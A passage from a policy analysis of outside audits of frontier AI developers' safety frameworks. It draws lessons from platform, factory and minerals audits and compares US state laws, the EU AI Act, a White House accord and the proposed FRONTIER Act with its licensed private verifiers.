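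The European Commission was already investigating X over the same duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on them, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. X then hired another auditor, BDO, for the second year, and BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that auditors should often withhold an opinion during an investigation because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. In the first year, auditors did this for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The argument has some merit, but auditors could instead limit their conclusions to the evidence they have seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts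 them.

X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence. But the change meant that a critical auditor lost the work and nobody followed up on its findings. A platform under investigation can now expect less scrutiny from its auditor than one that is not under suspicion.

The Commission's decisions have not yet shown how accurate the audits of risk management are. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, but it was still investigating X's risk management, so the fine neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's findings on that subject. In June 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. That finding cannot be used to check the 2024 audit, because the auditor had withheld its opinion on those duties.

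### Which comparisons hold for AI

The Accord is the most encouraging case and one of the hardest to copy. Engineers can calculate how much weight a column can carry, and a second engineer can measure the same column and check the result. AI auditors have no method as reliable for judging whether a model is misaligned. The Accord is a better guide to auditing the parts of a framework that people can inspect directly, such as who has access to model weights and whether a filter covers every route to the model.

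Brands also had more power over factories in Bangladesh than customers have over frontier AI developers. More than 200 brands could choose among well over 1,000 factories, and a factory that lost all those brands at once would probably have closed. Customers of frontier AI have far fewer alternatives, so governments would probably have to apply most of the pressure that brands did.

The violence in Congo is also a weak comparison, because researchers could count violent events every month and compare districts, which they cannot do with AI catastrophes. The harm to miners has no obvious parallel either, since an AI company that refuses a risky customer seldom deprives a whole region of work. But it is relevant that armed groups moved from tin to gold, because people who want to misuse AI can also move to a product with weaker controls.

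Online platforms resemble AI developers more closely. They assess their own risks under vague standards, and few firms can audit them. But the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, while a voluntary audit of an AI developer carries no such penalty. Users and researchers can also see many of a platform's failures. If an auditor overlooks a dangerous model that only the developer's staff use, it may go unnoticed outside the company.

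| Feature | Where it appeared | What happened | Comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sets its own standard | Online platforms | Auditors mostly approved the process and asked for clearer policies | Close |
| Auditors rely on documents | Smelters and refiners | They seldom challenged the company's decisions | Close |
| The main danger is outside the audit's scope | Rana Plaza | Audits could not have revealed the weak building | Close |
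| A company can avoid an audit by making no claim | US minerals rule | Seven audits among 1,017 filings | Close where audits are voluntary |
| The company can replace a critical auditor | X | The new auditor withheld its opinion on disputed duties | Close |
| Controls cover only part of the market | Congolese gold | Violence spread around gold mines | Fair, because misuse can also move |
| Independent experts inspect, publish and return | Bangladesh Accord and Alliance | Factories repaired most of the hazards | Fair for security and filters, weak for misalignment |
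| Buyers agree to leave together | Bangladesh Accord | Factories risked losing most of their orders | Weak, because customers have few alternatives |

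## Laws, agreements and proposals for regular audits

No law in force yet requires a yearly audit of a frontier developer's safety framework. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require one starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this law with the rules in California, New York and the EU, which mostly rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

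### The rules as of December 2026

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three states use much the same template. Most duties in their laws fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Developers of such models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security.

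The tables also include two texts without legal force: the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, and the White House accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

| Rules | Who they apply to | Published framework | Outside audit | What the auditor must examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Every year | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and with the company's own framework |
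| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that verify or audit AI | No | Optional | Risks, or compliance with state law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | A summary, where needed to manage risk | None of the framework, but outsiders usually test the model | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards |
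| White House accord | Six companies | None reported | Promised | Internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with high spending on AI | Yes | Every year, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Compliance with the company's framework, and for the largest, its adequacy |

| Rules | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
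| California SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and a report on each new model | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | None for going without an audit | January 2027 by default, with state rules to follow |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, while the EU's AI Office gets fuller versions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
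| White House accord | None reported | None | September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audit summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day | A year after it becomes law |

A first fine of $1 million in Illinois would hardly affect a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, which takes in that much in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

### What Illinois auditors will examine

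The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the theft of model weights and risks from models that only its staff use. The yearly audit covers compliance with this whole part of the law.

The auditor therefore checks the company against both the law's requirements and its own framework, which the law requires the company to follow. The law's requirements include covering all ten subjects in the framework and publishing a report with each new model. Neither standard requires the auditor to decide whether a threshold is low enough or a safeguard strong enough.

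A company could satisfy the wording of the law with a framework that promises very little. For example, the framework could say that senior staff review test results before each release and consider suitable safeguards. An auditor who found the minutes of those meetings might have to conclude that the company complied. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an auditor could reject an empty document, but probably only the weakest frameworks could be rejected on this basis.

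A company can also change its framework before telling the public, because it has 30 days to publish a significant change and the reason for it. For example, it could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. The law does not specify which version applies in the meantime. An auditor should hold the company to the version that was public at the time, since the duty is to follow a published framework.

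The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law does not mention interviews or access to the models, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. An auditor who relied only on documents could miss a broken filter. The law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". An auditor could argue that these require interviews and tests, but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI.

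Employees who talk to the auditor may have little protection from retaliation. The Illinois General Assembly prohibited retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it didn't include reports to the auditor. Other employment laws may help, though employees could reasonably want protection in writing after OpenAI's October dismissals.

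The independence rules are also weak. The law prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it after a bad report. The law also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Anthropic's with Accenture would count.

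Latham & Watkins notes that the law takes effect a year before the audit duty does. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029, because the duties to have a framework and to have it audited begin on the same day.

Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own law, but only if the federal rule requires audits that are at least as strict. The White House accord would presumably not qualify, because it is voluntary.

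### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to follow their published frameworks, but neither requires a yearly outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A company can satisfy both laws with the same vague framework that would pass in Illinois. SB 53 does require the framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the company decides how large a role to give them.

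Both states can fine a developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public about it. Their attorneys general would first have to learn of the breach, perhaps from a whistleblower or an incident report. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The Government Operations Agency will write the rules for choosing and regulating the organisations under SB 813, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

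These laws regulate auditors and could improve audits, but only another law or a contract can require a company to have one. A company could hire a registered auditor to examine one narrow product and never have its safety framework checked. Still, the register could prepare California for compulsory audits. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a 2025 version of the bill that would have set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law.

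### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU holds developers to a stronger external standard than the American states do. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks, so a developer could follow a weak framework exactly and still break the law.

The Code of Practice also requires developers that sign its safety chapter to cover four risks in their frameworks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers still decide how much of each risk to accept, but must justify their decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

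At least once a year, signatories assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they followed it, then send the assessment to the AI Office. An audit should cover both questions, but here the company assesses itself. Outside evaluators must usually also test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A company could try to meet the second exception by offering terms that few evaluators would accept, so the AI Office should ask to see the offer.

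The EU relies on its own officials to catch such behaviour. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers also apply to companies that haven't signed the Code.

### The White House accord

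The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

A company could satisfy a promise this general by hiring almost any firm to examine almost anything. For instance, an accounting firm could confirm that the board committee met four times and never look at any safety tests. The accord still helps outsiders, who can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, publish the audit's scope and say what standard the auditor used. A company that falsely claimed to have been audited might also break laws against misleading the public.

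### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more ambitious than any of the state laws because it would require two different checks. The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, much like the one in Illinois. The auditor would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass simply by making no commitments.

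The second check would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each would hire a verifier licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, so managers could not edit the report first.

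The bill's definition of "adequate" has serious problems. It requires a developer to reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A 5% chance of catastrophe has an expected cost of $50 billion, so the model would pass. It would fail only if the chance were 10% or higher.

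Nobody can measure such a chance precisely. One honest verifier might estimate 2% and another 15%, and they would reach opposite conclusions. The definition also doesn't require every worthwhile safeguard. If a model already passed, the developer could refuse to spend $1 million on a filter that would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%, even though the filter would reduce the expected cost by $25 billion. The regulations could fix this by having verifiers assess whether further safeguards would be worth their cost.

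A verifier could not stop a release itself, but if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days under a provisional order, or for 90 days at a time under a final one. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

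The bill would also override closely related state laws, including Illinois's audit requirement. Overriding these laws would be worthwhile if Congress kept both checks and gave the Commerce Department the staff to supervise them, but not if it weakened the checks.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could join a package eligible for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

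Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what the new majority will do about AI. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the main committee responsible for the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). The proposal for outside audits may survive the change even if this bill does not. The Democrat Sam Liccardo told Saxena that outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

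### The proposal for licensed private verifiers

The bill's second check is based on an idea set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

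Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and government agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. But if governments leave the work to industry, companies answer to nobody the public elected. Under their proposal, elected governments would set the goals, and private regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting them. A regulator that developed a faster and more reliable test for dangerous capabilities could win business from its rivals.

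Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no donations from corporations, has promoted a version of this idea to American lawmakers. A January 2026 legislative analysis, California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom as the source of that bill. The law firm Pillsbury suggested in 2025 that an early version of the bill might let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in court, which would give developers a further reason to take part. Lawmakers have since amended the bill, so Pillsbury's comment is a poor guide to the final law. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such protection.

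Protection from liability could attract developers to a voluntary scheme, since a certificate that costs a few million dollars might save a developer billions in damages. But this protection would also shift losses to victims. If a certified model helped criminals shut down a hospital and the certificate were a complete defence, the hospital could recover nothing from the developer, even if the verifier had missed an obvious flaw. Under a narrower rule, a court could treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which the hospital could rebut by showing that the developer had hidden something or ignored a warning.

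### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Keller Scholl, a critic of the proposal, argues that competing verifiers will favour speed and low cost because developers are the paying customers and bear only part of the harm if a verifier misses a danger.

Speed is probably the bigger problem. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day but cannot go on sale without a certificate. A strict verifier charges $2 million and takes 60 days, while a lenient one charges $1 million and takes 20. Choosing the strict one would cost the developer an extra $1 million in fees and delay $400 million of revenue. Even a developer that cared about safety would be tempted to call the shorter assessment good enough.

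Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure before 2008, but the EU's system for medical devices more closely resembles the proposal. Governments license private certifiers, and a manufacturer can choose among those qualified for its product. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. French authorities withdrew the implants in 2010.

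In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices. The case shows that licensing certifiers gives little protection if the rules let them rely on paperwork. It doesn't prove that competition made the certifier careless, and TÜV Rheinland says the company deceived it too. The EU has since required surprise visits at least once every five years and made licences harder to get. Fewer certifiers qualified, and manufacturers complained of long waits.

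Supporters of private verifiers can reply that the government controls the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier with several large clients would have a lot to lose, which should deter carelessness about failures that come to light quickly, such as a filter that users can easily get around. The Brumadinho collapse suggests that the threat of losing a licence would do much less to deter carelessness about rare catastrophes.

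The bill would also reduce the pressure to audit quickly, because verifiers would assess a company continuously and would not have to approve each model before release. But the developer would still choose the verifier and could prefer one with a reputation for mild reports. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' independence from the AI industry, which might expose such choices but would not prevent them.

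It would be better for the government to assign and pay the verifiers, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Verifiers could then compete on quality for a place on the government's list. Developers could no longer choose their own verifier, a freedom that Hadfield and Clark see as a source of innovation. That loss seems worth accepting for catastrophic risks, since a developer is a poor judge of which verifier protects the public best.

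### Direct inspection by a public authority

Governments could also carry out inspections themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Operators pay the commission fees but can't choose the inspectors or end the inspections after a critical report. An equivalent authority for AI could place staff inside each frontier developer, with a legal right to see models, logs and messages.

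Public inspectors would avoid much of the commercial pressure that private verifiers face. Legal powers to demand evidence and stop a release would make their findings harder to ignore, and voters could hold a government responsible if it failed.

A public authority can still become too close to the industry or lack the staff to do its job. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation later criticised the agency's oversight. An AI authority would find it even harder to hire, because developers pay the same specialists far more than most governments can. Political leaders might also press it to treat a national champion leniently or to punish a company they dislike.

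A US executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days.

That arrangement lacks most of the advantages of public inspection. Developers can decline, and the government has kept its framework for reviewing the models confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish it. Some test methods should stay secret, but without the criteria, the public cannot tell whether a reviewed model met a demanding standard or the government simply had a month to try it.

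Private verifiers could check release records, access lists and filters, and public officials could repeat a random sample of those checks, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Officials would also make the final decision on whether a developer's remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable, because the people who would bear that risk did not choose the verifier. This would take far fewer specialists than inspecting everything, so a government could start before building a full inspectorate.
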